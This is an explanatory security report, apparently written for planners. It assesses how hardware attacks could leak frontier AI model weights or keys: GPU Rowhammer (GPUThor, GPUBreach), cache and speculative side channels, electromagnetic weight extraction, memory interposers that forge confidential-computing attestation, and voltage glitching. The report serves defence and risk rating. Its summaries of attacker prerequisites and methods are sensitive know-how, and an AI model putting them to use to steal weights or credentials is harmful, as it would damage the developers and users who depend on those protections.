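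NVIDIA's new notice, dated 21 August 2026, still recommends ECC. The other recommended measures, according to OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access*, are turning on the IOMMU, monitoring error reports and restricting untrusted programs. Keeping ECC on the list makes sense because it lengthened the attack on the A6000 from about a minute to about four days. A rating that assumed ECC stopped the attack should rise, but it should still give ECC some credit.

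A yearly review of ratings could miss these developments for months. The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, about nine months after the original advice, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August. For those four months, NVIDIA and the large cloud companies knew that ECC could fail, while planners elsewhere could only have inferred it. The Next Web gave 15 November as the release date for the exploit code, which would reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

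### High-bandwidth memory

NVIDIA's A100 and H100 accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of memory. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of an A100 in 2025 and saw no bit flips. In the 2026 GPUThor tests, they saw none on an A30, which also has HBM, or on several cards with other memory, including the L4 and L40 server cards and the newer generation of workstation cards.

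These results are encouraging but weak. The researchers had developed their methods on cards like the A6000, and memory of another design may have defences that require a different approach. They saw no bit flips even on the A6000 under the first arrangement they tried in 2025, and would have reported it as safe if they had stopped there.

HBM is not physically immune either. Lin and colleagues cite test-rig measurements in which bits in an older version, HBM2, began to flip at around 20,000 row openings. That threshold is higher than the A6000's, but GPUThor reached up to 110,000 openings between refreshes on GDDR6. If an attacker could reach a similar rate on an HBM card, the higher threshold would offer little protection, and the card would depend on its tracker and its ECC.

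In *ColumnDisturb*, Yuksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) studied a related effect that spreads along the columns of a chip instead of to neighbouring rows. All four HBM2 chips they tested were vulnerable, with 1.6 to 2.4 times as many bit flips as leakage alone caused. But they had suspended refreshing for one to four seconds, and a working card refreshes its rows dozens of times a second. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about the capacitors but very little about whether an attack would succeed.

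Newer HBM is even harder to assess from outside. The H100's memory corrects single flips within the chip, so a tester who sees no errors can't tell whether there were no flips or many isolated ones. By the same arithmetic, visible errors would stay very rare for a long time and then increase quickly. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUBreach paper that NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor Blackwell among those that may be affected.

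The Toronto group's published tests don't include an H100 or anything newer. For a company whose weights are on such accelerators, a direct attack is still theoretical, though measurements on older chips support the possibility. A well-designed test on an HBM3 card could strengthen or weaken the case within months.

### What the attacker needs first

None of these attacks works from a distance. The attacker needs:

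- permission to run programs on the graphics card, though not administrator rights
- a vulnerable card, which so far means certain NVIDIA models with GDDR6
- time for preparation, from under a minute with ECC off to about four days with it on
- in some versions, the IOMMU off or the location of certain data in the operating system's memory, which the researchers assumed an attacker could learn through a separate side channel

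A laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6 memory showed no bit flips, so GDDR6 alone does not make a card vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable models are workstation cards, but one, the RTX 3060, is an ordinary desktop card.

The first condition is the hardest to meet at a careful company. Attackers can rent time on a shared cloud card but not on servers that a developer keeps for its own models. NVIDIA also offers ways to divide a shared card's memory between customers, or to assign the whole card to one customer under confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while in use, even from the machine's operator. Lin and colleagues expect both arrangements to block tampering between customers, because the attacker and the victim would no longer share a memory bank. It is unknown whether GPUBreach would work in either setting.

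An attacker targeting dedicated servers must already be running code on them, perhaps through malware hidden in a software package or a contractor's account with limited rights. Rowhammer extends that access to root. A company that keeps untrusted code off its graphics cards removes most of the opportunity for this attack.

### From flipped bits to copied weights

A thief has to read the weights, but Rowhammer by itself only changes them. RAMBleed, an attack on ordinary memory, is a partial exception because it infers the values of nearby bits from whether a flip occurs. Lin and colleagues saw flips on the A6000 depend on nearby data in a way that might allow a similar attack, but they left it for later work.

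The page-table attacks get around this limitation because an attacker who controls the page tables can read memory as well as write to it. Lin and colleagues demonstrated this with GPUBreach on language models of about seven billion parameters, running on the same card as the attacker's program. They copied the roughly 16 gigabytes of weights in about a minute and a half. They used the copies only to identify each model's family, but a thief would want a complete copy of the weights. In a separate test, they recovered secret encryption keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

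At that speed, reading a terabyte would take about an hour and a half, so reading is unlikely to be the bottleneck. A bigger difficulty is that an A6000 holds only 48 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights would fill more than 20 of them. A company would normally spread such a model over HBM accelerators, where the attack hasn't worked. The thief must then get the data out of the building or cloud account without anyone noticing the traffic.

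Root access to the computer offers an easier path. It can expose weights stored on disk and the passwords and access keys of everyone who uses the machine. An engineer's workstation with an A6000 might never hold the company's best model but still have a login to the servers that do. The attacker would need Rowhammer only on the workstation and could then use the stolen login to reach those servers. No experiment has carried this attack through to a frontier model, and there is no public record of real attackers using Rowhammer on graphics cards, but each step after gaining root is common in ordinary intrusions.

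HBM therefore protects the accelerators better than it protects the weights, which users may also be able to reach from machines with GDDR6 cards. A company checking its exposure should include every GDDR6 card in those machines, including the ones on engineers' desks, which are the easiest to forget.

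## What have side-channel and electromagnetic experiments shown, and could they leak a model's weights?

Researchers have recovered a neural network's weights by measuring the electromagnetic signals of the chip it ran on. One of the best-known experiments recovered 9,564 weights from a small circuit board with its heatsink removed, whereas a frontier model has hundreds of billions or more. Other experiments have taken encryption keys and login tokens from production clouds. For most companies the keys are the bigger worry, because a key is small enough to be stolen through even a very slow leak.

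### Processor timing and speculative execution

Main memory is slow, so processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. A program can time its own memory accesses to find out what is in a shared cache, which reveals something about what other programs using that cache have been doing.

Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in 2018, made this much more serious. To save time, a modern processor runs a program's likely next steps early and discards the results if those steps turn out to be wrong. But the discarded steps leave traces in the cache. An attacker who can influence which steps the processor tries can make it fetch somebody else's secret, then work out the secret from cache timing. *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025), a survey of attacks on memory, describes these as the first attacks to show that discarded steps could leak data across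 the boundaries between programs.

Removing the cause would slow computers down a lot, so manufacturers and cloud companies have mostly blocked individual attacks as they appeared. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested how well this had worked on Google's and Amazon's clouds in *Rain*. They combined L1TF, a flaw in older Intel processors that researchers discovered in January 2018, with a common pattern of code that is harmless by itself. On Google's cloud, the combined attack, L1TF Reloaded, stole a web server's private key from another virtual machine on the same computer in 25 of 28 attempts. The successful runs took 14.2 hours on average, though the slowest step alone could take from half an hour to three days. When they added heavy disk, network and memory traffic, all ten further attempts succeeded in about the same time.

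This is a strong, realistic demonstration. The researchers rented their machines through ordinary customer accounts and had no inside information about Google's software. Neither company's monitoring detected anything during several months of work. Google paid them a bounty of over $150,000. However, they rented whole physical computers to avoid endangering other customers, so they skipped the step in which a thief would have to get a virtual machine onto the same computer as the victim's.

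On Amazon's cloud, the same attack read some of the host computer's own data but nothing belonging to another customer. Amazon had already removed customers' memory from the region the attack could reach, and Google has since deployed a defence with the same aim. Processors in both clouds had the same flaw, so a rating based only on the type of chip would have been wrong for one of the clouds.

*Rain* reports a reading speed of about one byte a second, and on Google's cloud roughly half of those bytes were wrong. The errors hardly mattered for a key, because the researchers could check their answer mathematically. Reading the key took only 24 minutes. The researchers spent three-quarters of the total time finding a starting point in the computer's memory.

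*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) describes an attack on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' small programs inside shared processes. The researchers found ways to place their program in the same process as a target, then read a login token from the target at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast as earlier attacks. Cloudflare's team found no sign that anyone was actively exploiting the weakness.

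These attacks read the memory of ordinary processors. While a model is running, its weights are mostly in the accelerators' memory, which the attacks don't reach. But the keys that decrypt the weights, and the credentials for the storage they are loaded from, usually pass through an ordinary processor. L1TF doesn't affect newer Intel chips, so a server built around current accelerators is probably safe from L1TF Reloaded, but older machines that handle logins or build software may be vulnerable.

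### Leaks between users of one graphics processor

Graphics processors also have shared caches and working memory. The best-known leak between their users is LeftoverLocals, the graphics-memory leak on RAND's list, which did not depend on timing. Some graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination didn't clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read what the previous one had left there. The discoverers used this to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user of the same machine. The flaw did not affect NVIDIA's cards.

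LeftoverLocals could leak megabytes at a time, so not every leak of this sort is slow. However, it leaked only what was in the working memory at the time, and its discoverers targeted conversations rather than weights.

In servers with several graphics processors, researchers have also observed one processor's cache from another. This let them identify which programs were running and learn something about the structure of a small neural network, but they did not get its weights. The Rowhammer attack that copied whole language models was far more damaging.

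Like Rowhammer, all of these attacks need the attacker's code to run on the victim's machine. That can happen even on a developer's own servers, since research clusters often let many employees and contractors run jobs on the same machines. Clearing memory between jobs, and not running jobs of different sensitivity side by side, would remove much of this risk.

### Measuring the signals of AI hardware

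When a chip changes a stored bit, it uses a little energy and gives off a faint electromagnetic signal. The signal depends on the data, so someone with a nearby probe can learn about the data without running code on the chip.

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A chip can't do a long sum all at once, so it keeps a running total:

$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

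Here $x_j$ is an input, $w_j$ is a weight and $s_j$ is the total so far. If an attacker knows the inputs and the previous total, only one weight is unknown. A 16-bit weight in the usual range has about 35,000 possible values. The attacker can predict the signal each value would cause and see which prediction best matches the measurements. If the attacker could measure only the sum of eight unknown 16-bit weights, there would be $2^{128}$ combinations, too many to test. Recovering weights therefore depends on separating the steps of the calculation.

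In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered part of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, from two NVIDIA Jetson boards, which are small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. On the older board, they spent ten days recording signals and another day or two aligning the recordings, and they recovered 9,564 parameters from the network's first two layers. On the newer board, they recovered 316 weights from one layer in about two days total.

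Horvath and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's structure, has an identical board to practise on, can open the victim's device, and knows the inputs. In some cases the attacker must also choose the inputs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that the attack used around 15 million recordings. Each recording of the first layer contained 400,000 samples, so the experiment used something like six trillion samples to recover about 19 kilobytes of weights.

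After that, the analysis took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, five million weights would take one computer 57 years. Horvath and colleagues said that extracting a full model was beyond their own computing resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state. That is plausible for a network like EfficientNet, because many computers can share the work. A trillion weights would take a million such computers 11 years, so extracting a frontier model would require a much better method as well as a bigger budget.

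The methods are improving, though. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked tensor cores, the specialised units that large models rely on, which the earlier experiment did not attack. They recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a small network, again with a probe on a Jetson board. They modelled all the threads of the calculation that were using the same weight, instead of one thread at a time. This cut the recordings needed from millions to a few hundred thousand or fewer, and to about 10,000 in one favourable case.

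*Kraken* also describes a first attempt to measure signals from a distance. Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, ran on an RTX 4090 graphics card. An antenna was placed 25 centimetres from the chip and then a metre away, with glass in between. The card's signals were still detectable at a metre. A statistical test on 300,000 recordings showed that changing a single weight in the first layer measurably affected the signal.

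Detecting that a weight affects a signal is much easier than reading the weight. The authors estimate that finding one weight could take up to $2^{44}$ guesses, or about 18 trillion, and the attacker would have to hold the rest of the sum constant while guessing. They note that with a language model this might require something as drastic as disturbing the chip with a laser, and may not be very practical.

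### What leaks through a wall

A model's structure can be detected from much farther away than its weights can. Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, picked up signals from five kinds of consumer graphics card using equipment that fits in a backpack. They identified the types and order of a network's layers with 97.6% accuracy, and settings such as layer sizes with 94.0% accuracy. An average recording lasted about an eighth of a second.

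Most of their tests were at one metre. At five metres the accuracy for layers was still about 87%, but at seven metres it fell to 42%. A concrete wall made very little difference.

Each layer moves a lot of data in a characteristic pattern that lasts long enough for an antenna to pick up, but a single weight affects only a few bits for an instant. This explains why Xiao and colleagues needed a fraction of a second while *BarraCUDA* needed ten days, and why their six-metre range can't be assumed to apply to weights.

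The structure has some value to a thief. *BarraCUDA* assumed an attacker already knew it, and a company may regard an unusual design as a trade secret. Researchers at North Carolina State University have recovered a network's structure by placing a probe on one of Google's AI chips. The university lists conditions much like those for *BarraCUDA*: the thief must know the type of device, have access to it while the model is running, and own another one with the same specifications.

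Side channels can also leak conversations. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns recovering prompts and answers from language models on small devices. This is a serious privacy problem, but a stolen conversation does not bring a thief much closer to the weights.

### Cheap devices against confidential computing

RAND put confidential computing among its most urgent recommendations for protecting weights. In 2025, three attacks showed that someone who has opened the server can undermine confidential computing with little equipment.

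All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the other address. Its interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed it. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic between the processor and the memory.

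An attacker can learn from observing these server processors' encrypted traffic because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. The attacker can recognise repeated values and gradually build a dictionary of what they stand for. Intel's older technology for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the result with every write. Intel dropped that protection when it moved to servers, where it wanted to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

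WireTap, an attack on servers with DDR4 memory, cost under $1,000 and obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. TEE.fail extended the attack to the newer DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *Poster*, a summary of that work, that hobbyists could build the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an estimate of about $170,000 for such a set-up in earlier research.

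The TEE.fail attacker also needs control of the operating system. The device can monitor only one memory channel, while an Intel server with these protections has at least 16, so the researchers changed the system to put the data they wanted on that channel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls it a three-minute attack, but that doesn't include the time needed to get into the building or take over the operating system.

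The most valuable thing Chuang and colleagues took was an attestation key. Attestation is a signed statement that a machine is genuine and is running the expected protected software. A developer might require one before sending a machine the key to the developer's weights. The researchers could sign false statements with a key from a fully updated Intel server. They also passed NVIDIA's confidential computing check while running unprotected programs, by presenting another computer's attestation.

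*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack, because somebody has to install the device by hand. This is true of an attack on a particular machine, but a thief could instead buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to make another machine look trustworthy, without going near the victim's data centre. If the developer sends weights to any machine with a valid attestation, the guards at its own building are of little help. If it accepts only specific processors that it knows to be in secure places, the forged attestation fails. Chuang and colleagues describe lists of accepted processors as a defence, and some blockchain networks are already introducing them.

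Physical access isn't always necessary either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using software alone. They exploited flaws in the processor's security firmware and hardware controls, so this wasn't a side-channel attack. It still belongs in the same threat assessment because it undermines the same guarantee without requiring an interposer.

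### What the manufacturers replied

AMD doesn't plan to fix TEE.fail. It says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. It gave much the same answer about the kind of attack that Battering RAM uses in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the new research doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no update can change the encryption in existing processors.

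When manufacturers call an attack "out of scope," they mean that they don't promise their product will stop it, and the attack may still be easy. Manufacturers expect customers to provide the physical security, so a rating for these attacks should depend mainly on who can open the servers.

An attack outside a company's threat model may still get a fix. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another attack that requires physical access and is out of scope, yet AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. The exclusions also cover some attacks that don't require physical access. Researchers built a tool called TDXRay that lets a computer's operator track which parts of memory a protected virtual machine is using. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write software that doesn't reveal secrets through its memory use. A developer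 that runs weights on someone else's servers should check for such exclusions before relying on confidential computing to keep the operator out.

### How long a leak would take

RAND assumes that the size of frontier models makes it easier to detect or prevent their theft. For a slow leak, simple arithmetic shows how much the size helps. The time to copy something is its size in bits divided by the speed of the channel:

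$$t = \frac{\text{size in bits}}{\text{bits per second}}$$

One terabyte is $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. The table compares it with some smaller targets, assuming the leak is continuous and error-free.

| What the attacker copies | At 1 bit/s | At 1 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 4 minutes | A quarter of a second | Under a millisecond |
| A 20-megabyte set of fine-tuned weights | 5 years | 2 days | 3 minutes |
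| A 16-gigabyte model | 4,000 years | 4 years | 36 hours |
| A terabyte of weights | 254,000 years | 254 years | 93 days |

The measured speeds are near the slow end. Hertogh and colleagues reached one byte a second on Google's cloud. At that speed, leaking a terabyte would take about 32,000 years, even with no errors. Leaking a 256-bit key at the top speed of the Cloudflare attack would take 21 seconds.

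So an attacker with a side channel would usually do better to go after a key or a login credential. But a thief with a decryption key still needs a copy of the encrypted file, which is as big as the original, and a thief with access to the storage still has to move a terabyte out over the network. RAND recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, which would still work after a key was stolen.

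A company can also change its keys, which makes them less useful to a thief. An attack that takes 14 hours is of little use against a login token that expires after one hour, unless the attacker can do the slow part once and then read each new token quickly. Keeping important keys in separate security hardware also helps, because they never appear in the main memory that most of these attacks read.

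### When the weights themselves are a realistic target

Small models are an exception. A model with a billion weights stored at four bits each takes up half a gigabyte, and a leak of 1 kbit/s would copy it in about 46 days. A company that makes a small version of its best model to run on phones or cars also gives strangers physical access to the hardware, the situation *BarraCUDA* assumed.

Sometimes a thief needs to steal only part of a model and can download the rest. Many companies adapt a freely downloadable model with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a much smaller set. For a square block of $d^2$ weights, LoRA adds $2dr$ new ones, where $r$ is a small number that the developer chooses. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, that is 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. *Kraken* uses this case to argue that stealing weights from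 a distance may be worthwhile, but acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to a frontier developer whose original weights are also secret.

The third exception is a fast channel. At 1 Mbit/s, leaking a terabyte would take 93 days, which a patient state might accept. Storing the weights at four bits each instead of 16 would cut this to 23 days. None of the side-channel experiments against production clouds came close to that speed, but LeftoverLocals shows that a careless design can leak data in bulk.

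The calculation doesn't fit electromagnetic recordings well. In the experiments on Jetson boards, one recording contained traces of many weights at once, and Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking more layers would not require more recordings. If so, a thief could record for ten days, leave, and spend months on the analysis somewhere else. A larger model mainly adds computing work, and the attack is limited by whether the recordings are clear enough. A low rating for it should rest on the noise and the difficulty of getting close to the hardware, because the 254-year figure doesn't rule it out.

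### From a small board to a frontier cluster

The older Jetson board's graphics processor has one streaming multiprocessor, the block of circuits that does the calculations, and the newer board's has eight. An NVIDIA H100 has more than 100, and a frontier developer spreads a model over many such chips. Horvath and colleagues think their method would extend to large graphics processors, but the attacker might need several probes to cover one chip. Neither *BarraCUDA* nor *Kraken* tests that.

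The attacker would also have to know what the chip was calculating. In the laboratory, the researchers supplied the inputs. A busy service processes many users' requests together, so an outsider's prompts would be mixed with those of strangers. In *BarraCUDA*, going from one input to 16 in a batch raised the number of recordings only from about 300,000 to 500,000, which suggests that batching alone is not a large obstacle, but the researchers knew all 16 inputs.

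The effect of noise is harder to judge. A Wi-Fi router a metre from the target computer lowered the accuracy of Xiao and colleagues' attack by eight or nine percentage points. Data centres have rows of nearly identical accelerators, whose similar signals are likely to disrupt the attack much more than a router does. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas could separate the signals of different processors, but they left this for future work. An experiment with two cards side by side would be cheap, and planners would learn more from it than from another increase in range against a single card.

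Dedicated servers (single tenancy) keep out a stranger who rents a virtual machine, but not a technician. Guards and locked racks keep out most people with probes, but not an employee whose job includes opening servers or a state that can tamper with equipment before delivery.

Of all these experiments, the interposer attacks would differ least in a real cluster. They worked on the kinds of server processor that data centres use, and a technician replacing a faulty memory module has a good reason to have the case open. But the interposer fits only the removable memory that serves the ordinary processor. The high-bandwidth memory that holds the weights is built into the accelerator's package and has no slot for an interposer. The technician could get the server's keys this way but would still need a way to take the weights.

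## What evidence is there that real attackers have used side channels, emanations or hardware faults?

Spy agencies have read secret messages by picking up stray signals and sounds from cipher machines since at least the 1950s, and people use hardware faults to unlock games consoles and graphics cards they own. Plenty of test code exists for Spectre, Rowhammer and the other recent attacks on processors and memory, but no victim has been publicly confirmed. The sources range from declassified files to the memoirs of estranged spies, and some deserve much more trust than others.

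### What the Americans knew and what they found

The fullest official account is *TEMPEST*, an article for staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Schneier (2009), in *The Discovery of TEMPEST*, attributes it to Jeffrey Friedman and dates it to summer 1972. The NSA released it about 35 years later, with large parts blacked out.

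In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs was testing a device that the US Army and Navy used to encrypt teleprinter messages. Each time the device stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and the researcher found that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals in the field, and told Bell to prove it. Bell's engineers set up their equipment in New York, roughly 80 feet from a working Signal Corps cipher centre on the opposite side of Varick Street. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the text.

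This realistic demonstration convinced the sceptics within a day. Bell built a shielded version of the device, but it had trouble shedding heat and was hard to maintain, so the Signal Corps only warned commanders to control an area about 100 feet across. People forgot the problem after the war, until the CIA read plain text from the same device in 1951, a quarter of a mile along its signal line. The NSA then found that every cipher machine it tested gave off signals. It told stations to control a zone of 200 feet in every direction. It chose that distance because most stations could manage it, and had no hard evidence that interception was impractical from farther away.

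All of this shows what American engineers could do to American machines. The article's evidence about adversaries consists of suspicious finds. In 1962 an officer in Japan noticed a hidden antenna under the eaves of a hospital carport, about 100 feet from a small US cipher centre. It was gone by the next day. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, along with a large metal grid in the concrete ceiling above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Ordinary microphones, probably there to record conversations, could also pick up a cipher machine well enough for an analyst to exploit the sound. Friedman also points to Soviet standards from 1954 that limited radio interference from teleprinters much more strictly than interference from industrial motors, although teleprinters produced much less of it to begin with. This suggests that the Soviet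 government knew emanations were a security problem.

Nobody found a decoded message with any of this equipment, so the finds are only weak evidence that the attacks worked, though they are good evidence that somebody was trying. Historians working from a wider range of archives conclude that Soviet intelligence did exploit emissions from cipher machines in Western embassies in Moscow, including the British one, and read the diplomatic traffic. If they are right, this is an observed use of emanations.

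### Two operations against Egypt

RAND credits the CIA with placing microphones below an Egyptian embassy. Peter Wright, a scientist at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, claimed in his memoir *Spycatcher* that the British had a similar success. The Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, dates the British operation, ENGULF, to 1956. It was meant to work out the settings of Egyptian Hagelin cipher machines from recordings of their sound.

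These were probably separate operations, so RAND and Wright can both be right. The American one appears in *Inside the Company*, a 1975 memoir by the former CIA officer Philip Agee. A review in the CIA's *Intelligence in Recent Public Literature* places Agee's career in Quito, Montevideo and Mexico City, whereas Wright worked for a British service at home.

Both memoirs need to be read with caution. The CIA's reviewer called Agee the agency's first real defector, which confirms that he had worked there but does little to support his details. Wright published in 1987, against the wishes of the British government. According to the National Archives' *The Spycatcher affair*, his book also alleged a plot to assassinate Egypt's President Nasser and a conspiracy to overthrow a Labour prime minister. Coldspur's *HASP*, a post on a history blog, calls Wright's testimony about a Soviet agent's wartime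 radio messages dubious. Those messages are a different subject, but doubts about that testimony affect how far to trust him when he is the only witness.

Even so, two officers of different services described much the same trick against the same country's machines, which makes each account more believable. The support is limited, because Wright could have read Agee's book, published 12 years earlier. The academic history that RAND cites for the CIA operation relies heavily on the two memoirs for this point, so it adds little independent confirmation.

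Another British operation, STOCKADE, had a clearer result. According to the Crypto Museum, MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ picked up emanations from the cables of French cipher machines and could read the traffic to and from the French embassy in London from 1960 to 1963. This account appears in the museum's biography of Wright, so his memoir may well be the original source here too. The biography also describes RAFTER, a 1958 operation that found Soviet agents' radio receivers by detecting a signal the receivers gave off. It was a real use of emanations, but it located equipment and didn't extract data.

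### Bugs, and a better way in

Some famous cases that look like emanation spying belong under another attack vector. In GUNMAN, the Soviet Union bugged IBM typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow from 1976 to 1984. According to the Crypto Museum, each bug collected the typed text and sent it to a nearby listening post in short radio bursts. The signal came from a transmitter planted in the typewriter, not from the typewriter's own emanations. A planner should therefore count GUNMAN as evidence of equipment tampering. Shielding a server room against natural emanations would be only part of the defence against such an attack.

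GUNMAN is also evidence that attackers may prefer other methods to collecting emanations. By 1976, if the historians are right, the Soviet Union had years of experience with emanations, yet it still planted devices in typewriters. A bug designed to capture text gives a cleaner result than an antenna that picks up stray signals. The CIA had a still better method, which was to weaken the cipher machines themselves. In 1970 it and the West German intelligence service bought Crypto AG, the Swiss company founded by the inventor of the Hagelin machines, and weakened the products the company sold to other governments. An agency that can read dozens of countries' messages this way has less need to eavesdrop with microphones.

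The most recent official evidence of state use on RAND's list is a 1988 US Navy security manual, which said that foreign governments "continually" attacked American systems to exploit emanations. An official manual is better evidence than an anonymous rumour, and the Navy may have seen secret reports. But the Navy also had a reason to stress the danger, because staff might otherwise have ignored the manual's rules. The passage RAND quotes names no country, victim or successful theft. It supports the claim that states were still trying to exploit emanations in the 1980s.

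These cases are better evidence of what states are willing to do than of what they could do to an AI data centre. Agencies rented rooms, planted sensors and worked for years on a single embassy. A state that badly wanted a model's weights might well make a similar effort.

### Criminals and industrial spies

RAND's evidence about private spies comes from the industrial-espionage cases in the 1996 book *Information Warfare*. RAND cites no prosecution for this kind of theft, so planners should look for the original case files before giving those accounts much weight.

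Criminals who can get close to a computer have simpler options. RAND describes a gang that posed as overnight cleaners at a Japanese bank's London office and installed keyloggers, devices that record what people type, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A USB stick that types commands into any computer it is plugged into costs $80. The laboratory set-up that uses an antenna to read cryptographic keys through a wall costs $3,000 and also needs an operator who can interpret the signals. A gang already inside the building would have little reason to use it unless the keyboards and USB ports were well protected.

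### Owners who attack their own hardware

Real attackers are known to have used deliberate hardware faults much more often, mostly on devices they own. The usual technique is glitching, which briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or clock to make the chip skip a step or misread a value.

Games consoles are the classic target, because they run only software that the manufacturer has approved. In 2011 hackers published a glitch for Microsoft's Xbox 360. A short pulse on the processor's reset line, at the right moment, made the console accept altered start-up software that should have failed a check. If the pulse came at the wrong moment, the console restarted and tried again. A group called Team Xecuter later sold chips that did something similar to the Nintendo Switch, which ordinary customers could install themselves or pay someone to install. In 2022 a US court sentenced one of the group's members,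 Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison.

In November 2026 the technique was shown to work on a chip that AI companies use. The CMP 170HX is a graphics card that NVIDIA sold for mining cryptocurrency. It contains the GA100, the same chip as the A100 data-centre accelerator, but NVIDIA disabled many of the chip's features by blowing fuses, tiny links in the chip that nobody can practically restore. The 8-gigabyte version of the card carries about 80 gigabytes of memory. Kate (2026), in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, found that a well-timed voltage glitch lets the owner blow more fuses, and that blowing some of them removes restrictions. This was a basic design mistake by NVIDIA, because blowing a fuse should only ever add restrictions.

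After the glitch, Kate's cards had 80 gigabytes of usable memory and about 120 to 126 working processor blocks, compared with 108 on a retail A100. They were also 18% faster than an A100 in one benchmark, though Amir (2026) pointed out in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that the claim of higher speed rests on that benchmark alone.

The method is fairly reliable. Ernicke, in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU*, reports that nine of ten cards reached the full 80 gigabytes. *NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that other owners repeated it with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, a cheap hobbyist circuit board. After informing NVIDIA, Kate decided to publish because a second researcher had found the flaw independently. The financial motive for modifying a card is clear, since *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* (Tom's Hardware) compares the modified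 card to one that costs $20,000.

So hobbyists can now cause a useful fault in a chip from the A100's family, using skills well within OC1's and a budget not far above it. That is more than a proof of concept in one laboratory. But the owners took nobody's data, and only NVIDIA lost out, because it wanted to sell the full version at a higher price. NVIDIA also uses fuses for security features, so a spy agency might try to weaken an accelerator with a glitch before it reaches a customer, though for now this is only theoretical.

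### Why an owner's success says little about a thief's

An owner attacking his own hardware can work at a bench for as long as he likes. He can remove the cooler, solder wires to the board and practise on a spare card, and if he ruins one, he loses only his own money. A thief in a data centre has to do the same work on a running machine that somebody else is watching.

The number of attempts makes a huge difference. If each glitch works with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

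$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers try the same glitch on the same chip, that one attempt in 10,000 works, and that each attempt takes a second. An owner who leaves the equipment running for eight hours has a 94% chance of success. A technician with ten minutes alone beside the rack has about a 6% chance. If each failed attempt crashes the server and the company investigates after the third crash, the chance falls to 0.03%.

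Restarts are also a bigger obstacle for a thief who wants weights or keys from an accelerator's memory than for the owner of a mining card. The owner wants the hardware, which is still there after a hundred restarts. The thief needs the data to be in memory when the glitch works, and a restart will often have cleared it.

The owner's case does apply when the thief can become an owner, for example by buying a phone that holds a small model or a server that holds an attestation key. For these attack vectors, the history of consoles is probably the best evidence, and it suggests that when thousands of motivated owners have a protected device, someone will eventually defeat its protections.

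### Spectre and Rowhammer

By contrast, as of December 2026, no public investigation has confirmed that an attacker stole from a real victim using Spectre, a related attack or Rowhammer, all of which run as software on someone else's machine. The successes of 2025 and 2026 against clouds, graphics cards and confidential computing all came from researchers.

News reports sometimes treat test code as evidence of a real attack. Within weeks of the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown in January 2018, the testing company AV-TEST had collected more than 100 files that exploited them, most apparently variants of code that researchers had published. The weaponised Spectre exploit of 2021, which RAND mentions, turned up on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have dozens of antivirus programs scan it. Criminals, researchers, red teams and antivirus companies checking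 their own products all use such sites, so an upload shows that somebody had the file, but not that anyone used it in an attack.

The code would count as observed use only if it turned up on a victim's machine without the owner having put it there, or if an investigator or court linked it to a particular break-in. The 2021 file still matters to a planner because working code makes the attack easier to carry out.

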